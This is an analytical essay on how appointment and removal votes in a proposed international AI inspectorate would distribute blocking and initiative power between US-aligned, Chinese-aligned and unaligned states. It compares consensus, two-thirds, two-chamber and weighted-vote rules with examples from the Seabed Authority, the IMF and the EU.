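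Enlarging the council leaves the United States and China with all of their power to block but removes nearly all of their measured power to appoint. Scher and colleagues propose a way to consult other countries without this loss, in which the council could invite selected parties to join the debate and receive sensitive information in deliberative sessions. These guests would have no vote, so they would score zero on every power index, although taking part in the sessions would probably give them some influence.

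Allies add little power under consensus, because a single no vote is enough to block. If the fifteen-seat council used consensus and the two blocs each voted together, there would be eight independent voters, and only one of the 256 possible combinations of votes would pass a proposal. The American bloc's five seats would give it the same blocking power as one seat.

Blake and Payton, cited by Forethought, studied about 300 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 and found that small bodies and security bodies were more likely to require unanimity. An AI inspectorate run by two powers would be both small and a security body. Forethought also cites a survey in which people who work at international organisations thought bodies that decide by consensus were worse at solving problems.

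In a removal vote, the same veto protects the sitting director. A third member affects removal mainly when the two powers agree. If France joined the council, the United States and China would need French consent to dismiss a director even if both concluded that the director was incompetent.

### Two-thirds of fifteen

On its plainest reading, the September draft requires ten of the fifteen states' votes to appoint or remove a director, so six votes can block either decision. If the states vote separately, 4,944 of the 32,768 possible voting patterns reach ten votes, which is a power to act of 0.151.

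With the blocs in place there are only 256 patterns, and it is easiest to sort them by what the blocs do. The six unaligned states can vote in 64 ways in each case:

| US bloc (5) | Chinese bloc (4) | Unaligned votes still needed | Ways to get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 63 |
| yes | no | 5 | 7 |
| no | yes | 6 | 1 |
| no | no | 10 | 0 |

Of the 256 possible coalitions, 71 win, so the power to act is 0.277. The US bloc belongs to 70 of the winning coalitions and is missing from one, so it has 69 swings. The Chinese bloc belongs to 64 and is missing from seven, so it has 57. Dividing by the 71 winning coalitions gives a blocking power of 0.972 for the US bloc and 0.803 for the Chinese bloc. Dividing by the 185 losing coalitions gives initiative powers of 0.373 and 0.308. Each unaligned state has seven swings and a blocking power of 0.099.

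Neither bloc has a veto. To block a candidate, the United States needs one unaligned partner and China needs two. The American figure is so close to 1 because only a coalition of China's bloc and all six unaligned states can elect a director against the United States' wishes. If each unaligned state independently has an even chance of voting yes, the chance that all six do so is 1 in 64. A respected candidate from a large developing country could have a much better chance of winning all six votes.

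The indices understate the American advantage in a contested appointment. The US bloc has about 1.2 times as many swings as the Chinese bloc, but 62 of its 69 swings and 56 of China's 57 occur when the other bloc votes yes. If each bloc opposes the other's candidate, the American candidate needs five of the six unaligned votes and the Chinese candidate needs all six. If each unaligned state is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, the American candidate wins seven times in 64 and the Chinese candidate once. Both will usually fail, and the unaligned states could then propose a candidate of their own, who would need only one of the two blocs if all six supported them.

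*Removal.* China would need all six unaligned states to recall a director whom the United States protects, while the United States would need any five of them to recall one whom China protects. If the two powers agree that a director should go, they need one more vote, so the unaligned states can save the director only if all six vote no.

The council would take most other decisions by simple majority, including approval of challenge inspections, according to *Article III*. With eight votes needed, the US bloc can win with three unaligned states and the Chinese bloc with four. Exactly half of all possible voting patterns pass, so each bloc's blocking power equals its initiative power, at 0.656 for the United States and 0.344 for China. The US bloc therefore has nearly twice the power of the Chinese bloc with only one more seat. The gap in blocking power is much smaller under the two-thirds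 rule because both blocs are close to a veto.

Drafters who want to protect an independent director might require eight votes to appoint a director and ten to remove one. The same rule would also protect a captured director. The US bloc could install its candidate with three unaligned votes and then keep that person in office with one. China would need four unaligned votes to install its candidate and two to keep them. If appointment took ten votes and removal took eight, the US candidate would need five unaligned votes to get in over China's opposition and three to stay. Captured directors would then be rarer and easier to dismiss, but eight governments could also dismiss an honest director whose work had displeased them.

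### One changed seat

Suppose Japan wins an elected seat that an unaligned state used to hold. The US bloc now has six votes, the Chinese bloc has four, and five states are unaligned. Together the two blocs have the ten votes needed to win, so when both vote yes, they win under all 32 patterns of unaligned votes. Without China, the US bloc needs at least four of the five unaligned states, which can happen in six ways. China and all five unaligned states have only nine votes, so all 38 winning coalitions include the United States.

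| Seats: US, Chinese, unaligned | US blocking power | Chinese blocking power | Unaligned votes for a US candidate China opposes | Unaligned votes for a Chinese candidate the US opposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 6 | 0.972 | 0.803 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 6, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.684 | 4 of 5 | cannot win |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4, 4, 7 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

American blocking power rises only slightly, by less than 0.03, but no Chinese candidate can now win without American consent, and no coalition can dismiss a director whom the US bloc supports. China loses blocking power even though it keeps all its seats, because the United States can now override it with four unaligned votes instead of five. The unaligned states also lose influence, because the two powers no longer need any of them to appoint or remove a director.

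Such a veto might not last, because half of the elected seats come up for election every year. A director could take office while the US bloc had six votes and face a recall a year later, when the bloc had four.

### A conference of all states

In some organisations, a conference of all members confirms or dismisses the director. With 193 members, a two-thirds majority is 129 votes, so 65 votes can block a decision. No country has enough formal allies to come close to 65. The 29 original signatories of WAICO, China's AI organisation, would be 36 votes short of a block even if they all voted together, and the 38 founding members it had by November would be 27 short. The American-led Pax Silica declaration has 25 signatories, which would leave them at least 40 short.

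Blocking power is not a useful measure here. If the 38 states voted together and the other 155 flipped coins, the 38 would have a blocking power within a billionth of 1, even though a candidate they opposed could still win with 129 of those 155 votes. For a large conference, an analyst should report that the 38 need 27 more votes to be sure of blocking a candidate, and ask where China could find them.

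The shortfall depends heavily on how many states join the treaty. Thirty-eight votes would be enough to block a decision in a body of 113 members, or in a larger body if only yes and no votes counted and no more than 113 states cast them. An AI treaty would probably start with far fewer than 193 parties. If all of WAICO joined early, China could have a blocking minority at first and lose it as membership grew.

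Two-thirds of all members is also hard to reach, even for a popular proposal. The General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, which is 12 short of the 129 this rule would require. The rule makes it harder to appoint a director but also harder to remove one, since 65 governments can block a removal by voting no, abstaining or being absent.

### Majorities in two groups

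A treaty could instead require the consent of two groups. Suppose four of the fifteen seats belong to leading AI states, and a director needs the votes of at least three of those four and at least six of the other eleven. The leading states can supply enough votes in 5 of 16 ways (four ways to have three in favour and one to have all four). The others can do so in 1,024 of 2,048 ways. Multiplying gives 5,120 winning coalitions and a power to act of 0.156, almost the same as the 0.151 under two-thirds. The rule is about as hard to satisfy, but it distributes power very differently:

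| States voting separately | Blocking power | Initiative power | Smallest number that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any state, two-thirds of fifteen | 0.405 | 0.072 | 6 |
| Leading state, two groups | 0.6 | 0.111 | 2 leading states |
| Other state, two groups | 0.246 | 0.046 | 6 of the other eleven |

A leading state has a swing when exactly two of the other three leading states vote yes and the eleven reach their own majority. The first condition can be met in three ways and the second in 1,024, which gives 3,072 swings. One of the eleven has a swing when exactly five of the other ten vote yes and the leading states approve. Those conditions can be met in 252 ways and five ways, which gives 1,260 swings. The leading states gain both blocking power and initiative power, because two of them must act together to block and no single rival can hold up the others. A veto for each permanent member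 would instead raise their blocking power and cut their initiative power.

No set of weights can reproduce this rule. Suppose two winning coalitions each have three leading states and six others, and the first trades a leading state that the second lacks for one of the other states that the first lacks. The first then has two leading states and seven others, the second has four leading states and five others, and both lose. If states had weights, the trade would not change the coalitions' combined weight, so two coalitions that had each reached a quota could not both fall below it.

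The two-group rule is more exposed than two-thirds to pressure on single governments. Heilman proves that, among rules with the same power to act, a plain count of votes has the fewest voting patterns in which an outsider could alter the result by changing a fixed number of votes. The two rules' powers to act are close enough for a fair comparison. Under two-thirds, one changed vote can alter the result when nine or ten states are voting yes, which is 24% of patterns. Under the two-group rule, one changed vote can alter the result in 40% of patterns, because the deciding vote can be in either group.

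But most of that extra exposure is in the leading group, and the leading AI powers are the governments least likely to sell a vote on who inspects them. If an outsider can sway only the other eleven states, changing one vote alters the result in 14% of voting patterns under the two-group rule, compared with 24% under two-thirds. The two-group rule is therefore better for a drafter who worries about bribery of small states, despite Heilman's theorem.

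### Who sits in the small group

Who holds the four leading seats matters more than the vote count among the other eleven states. In one example, the alliances are still five US-aligned, four Chinese-aligned and six unaligned states, and the leading states are China and three US-aligned states. The American bloc can then satisfy the leading group alone, and no coalition can satisfy it without the American bloc. The other eleven states are two US-aligned, three Chinese-aligned and the six unaligned, and six of the eleven must vote yes. If both blocs vote yes, they need one unaligned vote, so 63 of the 64 possible patterns of unaligned votes pass. If the Chinese bloc votes no, the American bloc needs four unaligned votes, and 22 patterns pass.

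All 85 winning coalitions include the United States, which has a blocking power of 1. China has 41 swings and a blocking power of 0.482, and it needs three unaligned states to join it in order to block. Under a plain two-thirds rule that gave it no special status, its blocking power would be 0.803, so this arrangement would leave China weaker even though it officially recognises China as a leading AI state.

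Each bloc contains two of the four leading states, so three of the four can agree only if both blocs do, which gives each bloc a veto. The winning coalitions are the 63 in which both blocs vote yes and at least one unaligned state joins them. Each unaligned state has only one swing, and so almost no separate influence left. For the director's election, this comes close to the November draft's consensus between two powers, although thirteen other governments also take part.

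The vetoes change again when the leading group includes unaligned states. If it has two US-aligned states, China and one unaligned state such as India, the American bloc still has a veto, since no one can get three of the group's four votes without it. China has no veto of its own, but it can block with India or with three unaligned states outside the group. If the group has the United States, China and two unaligned states, neither bloc has a veto, but either can block with one of the group's unaligned members. Without those members, the American bloc needs two unaligned states outside the group to block and the Chinese bloc needs three, which gives each bloc six of the eleven votes outside the group. To appoint a director over the other's opposition, a bloc needs both of the group's unaligned members.

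A vote to remove the director would depend on the list of leading states at the time of the vote. A director who took office with two leading states on each side would have two protectors. If a review then replaced Russia with Japan on the list, China could no longer save that director alone. A treaty that defines the leading group by some measure of AI capability would allow such changes without an amendment, while a treaty that names the states would fix today's ranking for as long as it lasted.

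### The chambers of the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, has had to solve this problem. Its publication *The Council* describes a body of 36 members. Four seats go to states with more than 2% of world consumption or imports of the minerals concerned, four to large investors in seabed mining, and four to major exporters of the same minerals. Six go to developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries, and the remaining eighteen are used to balance the regions.

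Under the 1994 agreement in the United Nations' *A/RES/48/263*, members must first seek consensus. If that fails, a decision on a matter of substance needs two-thirds of the votes cast and is defeated if a majority in any *chamber* opposes it. Each group of four is a chamber, so three of its members can defeat a decision that the other 33 states support. The developing states in the other 24 seats form a fourth chamber, while the developed states in those seats vote but belong to none.

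Forethought summarises this as two-thirds plus a majority of each chamber, which is stricter than the treaty. If a chamber of four splits evenly, the decision fails under Forethought's version because two votes in favour are not a majority. It can still pass under the treaty, where a chamber blocks a decision only if a majority of its members oppose it.

The choice between "approved by" and "not opposed by" could decide whether the United States or China has a veto. Suppose an AI council of fifteen needed ten votes and allowed any three of the four leading states to block. If the states voted separately, 4,664 of the 4,944 two-thirds majorities could still pass a decision. A leading state would have a blocking power of 0.461 and any other state 0.389, a much narrower gap than when three leading states must approve. With two leading states in each bloc, neither bloc would gain a veto, and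 the results would be the same as under a plain two-thirds rule. To gain a veto from a second leading seat, a Chinese delegation would still need to insist on "approved by" three leading states instead of "not opposed by" three.

The Authority's members also had to decide who belongs in each chamber. The consumers' group reserves a seat for the state that had the largest economy when the Law of the Sea Convention entered into force in November 1994, if that state wants it. That state was the United States, so no other country can claim the seat by overtaking it. The United States has never joined the Authority. Forethought tentatively attributes this to the other members' refusal to accept weighted voting. If that is right, a reserved seat and a share in a chamber's veto were not enough to persuade the United States to join.

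The Assembly of all members first decides which states meet the criteria for the remaining seats. The secretariat has prepared an indicative list for every election since 1994, including this year's (International Seabed Authority, 2026). States in each group then nominate only as many candidates as there are seats, normally by rotation, so most of the choice is made before the Assembly votes. Italy and Russia won seats in the consumers' group for 2027 to 2030, according to the Authority's record of the election.

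A state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one. In an AI body with separate chambers for chip producers and large chip users, for example, China would do best to join the chamber with the most states friendly to it. The United States could respond by moving an ally into the same chamber. Membership rules that look technical could therefore take longer to negotiate than the voting threshold.

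The agreement also requires opponents, rather than supporters, to gather the votes when the Authority's expert commission recommends approving a mining company's plan. The Council can then reject the plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council takes no decision in the time allowed, normally 60 days, the plan goes ahead.

An AI treaty could treat a director's renewal in this way, with a second term following automatically unless ten of fifteen states objected. In the five-four-six council, the two measures of power would then swap values. Renewal would succeed in 185 of 256 patterns instead of 71, and each bloc would have the same number of swings as before. The US bloc's power to block a second term would be 69/185, or 0.373, and its power to secure one would be 69/71, or 0.972. China's figures would be 0.308 and 0.803. This rule removes the risk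 of an empty office, but it makes a first appointment worth eight years to whoever controls it.

### The rules compared

The figures below treat each bloc as one voter and use the five-four-six council unless the first column gives other seats. They apply the same rule to appointment and removal. In each pair, the United States comes first and China second. The last two columns count unaligned votes. "Never" means a bloc cannot appoint a director while its rival objects, and 0 in the last column means the bloc can prevent a removal by itself.

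| Rule | Power to act | Blocking power | Initiative power | Votes to appoint over the rival's opposition | Votes to stop a removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, United States and China only | 0.250 | 1 / 1 | 0.333 / 0.333 | never / never | 0 / 0 |
| Consensus of fifteen | 0.004 | 1 / 1 | 0.004 / 0.004 | never / never | 0 / 0 |
| Simple majority | 0.500 | 0.656 / 0.344 | 0.656 / 0.344 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
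| Two-thirds | 0.277 | 0.972 / 0.803 | 0.373 / 0.308 | 5 / 6 | 1 / 2 |
| Two-thirds, seats 6, 4, 5 | 0.297 | 1 / 0.684 | 0.422 / 0.289 | 4 / never | 0 / 2 |
| Two groups, leading seats 3 US-aligned, 1 Chinese | 0.332 | 1 / 0.482 | 0.497 / 0.240 | 4 / never | 0 / 3 |
| Two groups, leading seats 2 and 2 | 0.246 | 1 / 1 | 0.326 / 0.326 | never / never | 0 / 0 |
| Two groups, leading seats 2 US-aligned, 1 Chinese, 1 unaligned | 0.313 | 1 / 0.600 | 0.455 / 0.273 | 4, including the leading state / never | 0 / 1 leading state |
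| Two groups, leading seats 1, 1 and 2 unaligned | 0.250 | 0.844 / 0.656 | 0.281 / 0.219 | 4 / 5, including both leading states | 1 / 1 leading state |
| Two-thirds unless 3 of 4 leading states object, leading seats 3 and 1 | 0.273 | 1 / 0.800 | 0.376 / 0.301 | 5 / never | 0 / 2 |

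## Votes weighted by contributions, economy or computing power

The rules compared so far give the United States one vote on the council, the same as any elected member. A treaty could instead weight each state's votes by what it pays, the size of its economy or the computing power on its territory. The choice of weights would matter as much as the threshold. With one plausible set of weights, neither the United States nor China could block a director alone under a two-thirds rule, while with another the United States could appoint a director alone.

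### Contributions and national income

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) already provides the most convenient weights, which are each member's share of the UN's regular budget for 2025 to 2027. The United States' share is 22.000%, China's is 20.004% and Japan's, the third largest, is 6.930%. The Assembly starts from gross national income, averaged over three and six years, and lowers the shares of countries with heavy debts or low income per head. No state pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%.

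Only the United States reaches that ceiling, which limits its payments and would also limit its votes if votes followed payments. At market exchange rates, weights based on income alone would give the United States roughly a quarter of the world total and China about a sixth. If the drafters adjusted for differences in prices, China would have the larger share, so a treaty that said only "national income" would not settle which country got more votes.

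A state can block a decision alone if its share of the votes is larger than 100% minus the threshold, which means more than 25% under a 75% rule and more than 20% under an 80% rule. The table below applies this test to four sets of weights. The second set comes from the United Nations' *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations*, under which the five permanent members of the Security Council pay extra. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) lists the third set, the voting weights at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF's formula for a member's financial stake combines output, openness to trade, economic variability and reserves, but the actual weights lag behind the formula.

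| Weights | United States | China | Veto at two-thirds | At 75% | At 80% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | 22.000% | 20.004% | neither | neither | both | both |
| UN peacekeeping, 2025 | 26.158% | 23.785% | neither | United States | both | both |
| IMF | 16.49% | 6.08% | neither | neither | neither | United States |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | United States decides alone | United States | United States | United States |

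On the UN's regular scale, China has a veto at the 80% threshold by only 0.004 percentage points, which is equal to Andorra's share. The scale changes every three years. The Japan Times (2024) reported that China's share had risen by 4.75 points, so under the previous scale China would have had no veto at 80% and only a narrow one at 85%. A treaty that tied votes to whichever UN scale is in force could therefore give China a veto or take one away in 2028 without being amended.

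The shares also depend on who joins. The United States has never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, so the other parties cover its part. Algeria, for example, pays 0.087% of the UN's budget but 0.113% of the convention's, according to the convention's *Contribution table for the General Trust Fund for the Convention, 2025–2026* (2025). If every UN member except Japan and Germany joined an AI treaty, the American share would rise to 25.2%, enough for a veto at a 75% threshold. But if the treaty kept the 22% ceiling when rescaling its members' shares, as the convention does, the United States would stay at 22% and have no veto. A clause in the financial rules could therefore determine who can block the director.

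With very few members, weighted votes could leave most of them with no power. Suppose only the five permanent members of the Security Council joined, with votes on the UN scale and a two-thirds rule. The United States and China would together hold 81% of the votes, and either could block a decision backed by the other four states. Britain, France and Russia would have no power, because a decision would pass if and only if both the United States and China supported it.

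Weighting also changes which alliances can block decisions. If each of 193 states has one vote, the founders of WAICO, China's AI organisation, come closer to a blocking minority than the signatories of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. On the UN scale, the seven countries that launched Pax Silica hold 38.4% of the votes, enough to block a decision that requires a two-thirds majority. China and thirteen other members of WAICO, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Iran, hold 25.4%, enough to block if the threshold is 75% but not if it is two-thirds.

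### Computing power

Weighting votes by computing power has some logic, since the states with the most chips would undergo the most inspections. The two countries' shares are far more unequal than those for money. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of the research group's estimates, puts 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share may still be growing, since *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, gives a figure of 78% for the first half of 2026.

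With 72% of the votes, the United States would decide alone at any threshold up to 72%. Its blocking power and initiative power would both be 1, and every other state would score zero on every index. At a 75% threshold, it would need another 3% of the votes from other states but would still have a veto. China would get a veto only if the threshold rose above 90%. China would have little reason to admit inspectors if the United States could appoint their director alone.

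Other ways of measuring computing power change China's share by a factor of three, though none brings it close to the American share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 large systems, attributes about 75% of their performance to the United States, and Epoch AI gave China 15% on a similar basis in May 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner instead of location, and estimates that five American companies had over 70% of computing power at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies just over 5%. Counting chips instead of their performance gives China about 18%, 何 reports, but its chips are less powerful on average.

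The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. To get votes for these chips, China would have to admit it had them. This might encourage some disclosure, but a state would also gain votes by exaggerating. Worse, the director's staff would count the chips, so the director would help determine how many votes each government had in the next election for the job. Contributions are better weights, because a finance office can check who has paid.

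### Counting coalitions one voter at a time

With 193 voters there are about 10⁵⁸ coalitions, too many to list. But under a weighted rule, only a coalition's total weight decides whether it wins, so it is enough to count how many coalitions have each total. The method goes as follows:

1. Start with one coalition, the empty one, which has a total of 0.
2. Add a voter with weight *w*. Every existing coalition can now either leave the voter out or take it in. The new count at a total *t* is therefore the old count at *t* plus the old count at *t* − *w*.
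3. Repeat this for every voter. The counts at or above the quota add up to the number of winning coalitions.
4. To find a voter's swings, undo that voter's step, which leaves the counts for all the others. Then add up the counts from the quota minus *w* to just below the quota, since those are the totals at which the voter changes the result.

The original Council of the European Economic Community is a good test, because its swings are already known. Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 and Luxembourg 1, and a decision needed 12. Before Luxembourg joins the calculation, all the totals are even:

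| Voters added so far | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| and France | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| and Italy | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| and Belgium | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| and the Netherlands | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the 6 under a total of 8 consists of three coalitions that already had 8 votes and three that had 6 before the Netherlands added 2. Luxembourg can join any coalition in the row and add one vote. Seven coalitions in the row have at least 12 votes, and each wins with or without Luxembourg, so there are 14 winning coalitions.

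Undoing Germany's step means subtracting the coalitions that include it. At a total of 4, the count without Germany is 4 − 1 = 3, because one of the four coalitions is Germany joining the empty coalition. The same method gives 6 − 2 = 4, 6 − 3 = 3 and 6 − 4 = 2 for totals of 6, 8 and 10. Germany has a swing when the others have between 8 and 11 votes. There are 3 + 2 = 5 such coalitions without Luxembourg and 5 with it, which makes 10 swings. Luxembourg again has none, and Leech and Leech cite this in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions* as a plain fact that doesn't depend on any model of how states vote.

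Mathematicians write the whole calculation as a product, called a *generating function*:

(1 + *x*⁴)³ × (1 + *x*²)² × (1 + *x*)

Each bracket represents one country. Taking the 1 leaves the country out, and taking the power of *x* includes it, with the exponent as its number of votes. After the brackets are multiplied out, the number in front of *x*¹² is the number of coalitions with 12 votes.

The UN scale suits this method because it has three decimal places, so the weights can be written in thousandths of a percent as whole numbers that add up to 100,000. Adding 193 states takes at most about 19 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. The Shapley–Shubik index takes more computation because it depends on the number of members in a coalition as well as their weight, so the program needs a separate row of counts for each number of members.

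### Methods for large memberships

Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, approximated the voting power of the IMF's 178 members, who had about two million votes between them in 1999. The method separates a few large voters from the many small ones. For each way the large voters can divide, it approximates the small voters' total vote with a bell curve instead of counting it exactly. This works because the sum of many small, independent votes closely follows such a curve. Leech put eight members in the large group, so there were only 256 ways for them to divide.

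The same approach gives results for an AI body with all 193 UN members and votes on the UN scale. Here the large group is the six biggest contributors (the United States, China, Japan, Germany, Britain and France), and the other 187 states form the bell curve:

| Votes needed | Power to act | Blocking power, US / China | Initiative power, US / China |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.44 |
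| Two-thirds | 0.19 | 0.997 / 0.989 | 0.23 / 0.23 |
| 75% | 0.07 | over 0.999 / over 0.999 | 0.07 / 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.02 | 1 / 1 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
| 85% | 0.003 | 1 / 1 | 0.003 / 0.003 |

Under a simple majority, the United States has about a quarter more power than China, although its share of the vote is only two percentage points larger. When the two disagree, the American side starts two points ahead, and the other states often split closely enough for that to matter. Under a two-thirds majority, the difference almost disappears because a proposal nearly always needs both countries' votes to pass. Neither country has a veto at two-thirds or 75%, although their blocking figures are close to 1.

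Weighting makes decisions much easier to reach in this model, because a few heavy votes on the same side can produce a large majority. If each of the 193 states voted by coin flip, a proposal would reach two-thirds in 19% of votes with UN weights, compared with about two in a million with one vote per state.

Petróczy calculated exact figures for the IMF with a *decision diagram*, using the free Python package power-bdd. The diagram is like a flow chart that branches on whether each state in turn votes yes. The program merges branches that would lead to the same results from that point on, so the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of voters times the quota, instead of doubling with each added voter.

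A third option is random sampling. A program flips a coin for every state, checks whether a given state has a swing, and repeats this many times. If the true probability of a swing is *p*, *N* trials give a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), so halving the error takes four times as many trials. Ten thousand trials usually come within 0.01 of the right answer, and a million within 0.001.

Sampling is imprecise when swings are rare. At the IMF's 85% threshold, Leech puts the absolute Banzhaf index of the United States at 0.0000249. A million trials would contain about 25 American swings, but chance could easily make it 15 or 35. For an AI treaty with UN weights, exact counting is fast enough that sampling has no advantage under the coin-flip assumption. Sampling becomes useful when the analyst wants to model abstentions or allies voting alike, since the program can draw votes from any model.

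### Voting power at the IMF

The IMF is the best-studied weighted body, and it uses two thresholds. Its Board of Governors decides most matters by simple majority, but a few important ones need 85% of the votes. (At the IMF, "quota" means a member's financial subscription, not the votes a decision needs.) In 1999 the United States had 17.55% of the votes. Leech calculated what that share was worth at different thresholds:

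| Votes needed | US share of all swings | US blocking power | US initiative power | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.4% | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 15.9% | 0.983 | 0.276 | 0.219 |
| 70% | 8.2% | 0.9999 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| 85% | 3.6% | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Under a simple majority, the United States has far more power than its 17.55% share of the votes. The other 177 members hold 82.45%, so if each is equally likely to vote for or against, those in favour hold about 41% of all votes on average. The American vote decides the result whenever the other members in favour hold between 32.45% and 50%, which happens about three-quarters of the time. Japan, with 6.3% of the votes, has only 5.55% of the swings, the cases in which a member's vote decides the result.

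With an 85% threshold, the United States can veto decisions but has almost no other power. Its share of all swings, 3.573%, is barely above Japan's 3.565%, and about one coalition in 80,000 can pass a decision. In 1943 John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the negotiations that founded the IMF, warned the Americans that a four-fifths rule would limit their power to make changes as much as it increased their power to stop them, but they insisted on it. In 1969, when the United States wanted to pay a smaller share, the members raised the threshold from 80% to 85% so that it could keep its veto.

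Leech concludes that the United States would gain influence if the IMF decided everything by simple majority. This is reasonable for a government that mostly wants its proposals to pass. As the required majority rises from 60% to 85%, American blocking power increases only from 0.983 to 1, while its initiative power falls from 0.276 to almost zero. But the figure of 0.983 assumes that each finance minister is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, and the United States would worry about the occasions when most of them agreed against it. In an AI verification body, a government might give up much of its chance of choosing the director to be certain of blocking a hostile one.

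Leech also calculated the weights that would give each member a share of power equal to its actual share of the votes, which for the United States was 17.55%. The United States would need only 14.06% of the votes under a simple majority, but 69.78% under an 85% threshold. With the actual weights, each of the largest members is essential to nearly every winning coalition at 85%, so their shares of power are almost equal. If the United States had 69.78% of the votes, a proposal it supported would need only about half of the remaining votes, and the other large members would be essential much less often. Negotiators who wanted an AI treaty to produce a particular division of power would have to settle the threshold before the weights.

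Petróczy asks which threshold would bring power closest to the existing weights. With current figures for 191 members, the United States has 16.49% of the votes and 23.26% of the power under a simple majority. With an 85% threshold, it has 2.90% of the power, the same as Japan, China and Germany, although it is the only one of the four with a veto. Power matches the weights most closely at a threshold of 58% or 59%, depending on the measure used. At 58%, the American share of power is 16.93%, no member's share differs from its weight by more than 2.72%, and about 26% of coalitions could pass a decision.

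This result would not carry over to a body with UN weights. Ruff's formula, which Petróczy cites, finds the best threshold by adding one to the square root of the sum of the squared weights and halving the total. The formula works poorly with two voters as large as the United States and China, so the 66% it gives for the UN scale, compared with 61% for the IMF, is weak support for a two-thirds rule. At two-thirds, each of the two countries has about four times Japan's power with only about three times its votes.

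Petróczy uses the Banzhaf index and advises against the Shapley–Shubik index for bodies like the IMF, which have a few large voters and many small ones. This advice rests on earlier work by Leech, who found that the Shapley–Shubik index underestimated the influence of the largest member in shareholders' meetings. Evidence from shareholders is less convincing for governments. Petróczy also gives an example that counts against the Banzhaf index. One voter has 20% of the votes, 300 equal voters share the rest, and a decision needs half. The large voter's share of power is 24.92% by the Shapley–Shubik index and 99.89% by the Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index treats votes as independent coin flips, and 300 flips almost always split nearly evenly, which leaves the decision to the large voter. Small states that consulted each other would often vote the same way and could then outvote the large voter.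 The Banzhaf index would therefore probably exaggerate the power of a dominant state among many small ones in an AI body.

The IMF's Executive Board adds another complication. It has 24 directors, most of whom represent groups of countries and cast all of their group's votes together. Leech and Leech find that this leaves 41 countries with no voting power inside their groups, usually because one member has a majority there. Estonia's 920 votes counted for nothing in the Nordic and Baltic group even though no member had a majority. If an AI council gave shared seats to groups of states, drafters would need to run the same calculation within each group. (The Board's choice of the IMF's Managing Director involves several candidates at once, so it needs a different model.)

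### Rules that count both states and weight

Some organisations require both a majority of states and a majority of weight. Because both tests apply to the same voters, the analyst cannot count the coalitions that pass each test separately and multiply the results, as they could for majorities in two separate groups of states. The counting method still works if the program records each coalition's total weight and number of states.

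The four-voter election shows what the second test does. The United States has 4 votes, China 3, the Europeans 2 and the rest of the world 1, and a candidate now needs 7 of the 10 votes:

| Rule | Winning coalitions | US swings | China's swings | European swings | Swings of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 votes | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 votes and three of the four voters | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

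The United States keeps its veto, because the other three have only 6 votes. China loses its advantage over the Europeans and the rest of the world, since any two of the three can now form a majority with the United States. Requiring the support of a minimum number of states therefore hurts a middle-sized power more than one with enough weight for a veto.

When the council of the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, takes a formal vote, those in favour must represent 60% of the participating countries and 60% of the contributions. In an AI body of 193 states with the same rule and UN weights, a group could block a decision with more than 40% of the contributions or with 78 states. The United States could block with Japan, Germany, Britain and France, since together they would have 42.5% of the contributions. China could not exceed 40%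 without one of the large American allies, so it would otherwise need 78 states, 40 more than the 38 founders of WAICO.

The Council of the European Union normally needs the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, to pass a proposal. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35% of the population, so they could block any proposal if only the population requirement applied. The EU treaty prevents this by requiring at least four states for a blocking minority. With a similar clause in an AI treaty, neither the United States nor China could block a decision alone, even at an 80% threshold, which would otherwise give each of them a veto on the UN scale. Each would need three partners of any size and could recruit them without difficulty.

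A double majority can also limit the effect of extreme weights. Suppose a director needs the votes of ten of the fifteen council members, and those ten must hold at least half of the council's computing power. The United States could no longer appoint a director alone, but no group could reach half of the computing power without it. The rule would be equivalent to requiring ten votes and giving only the United States a veto. Drafters could get the same result without measuring computing power by writing that veto into the treaty.

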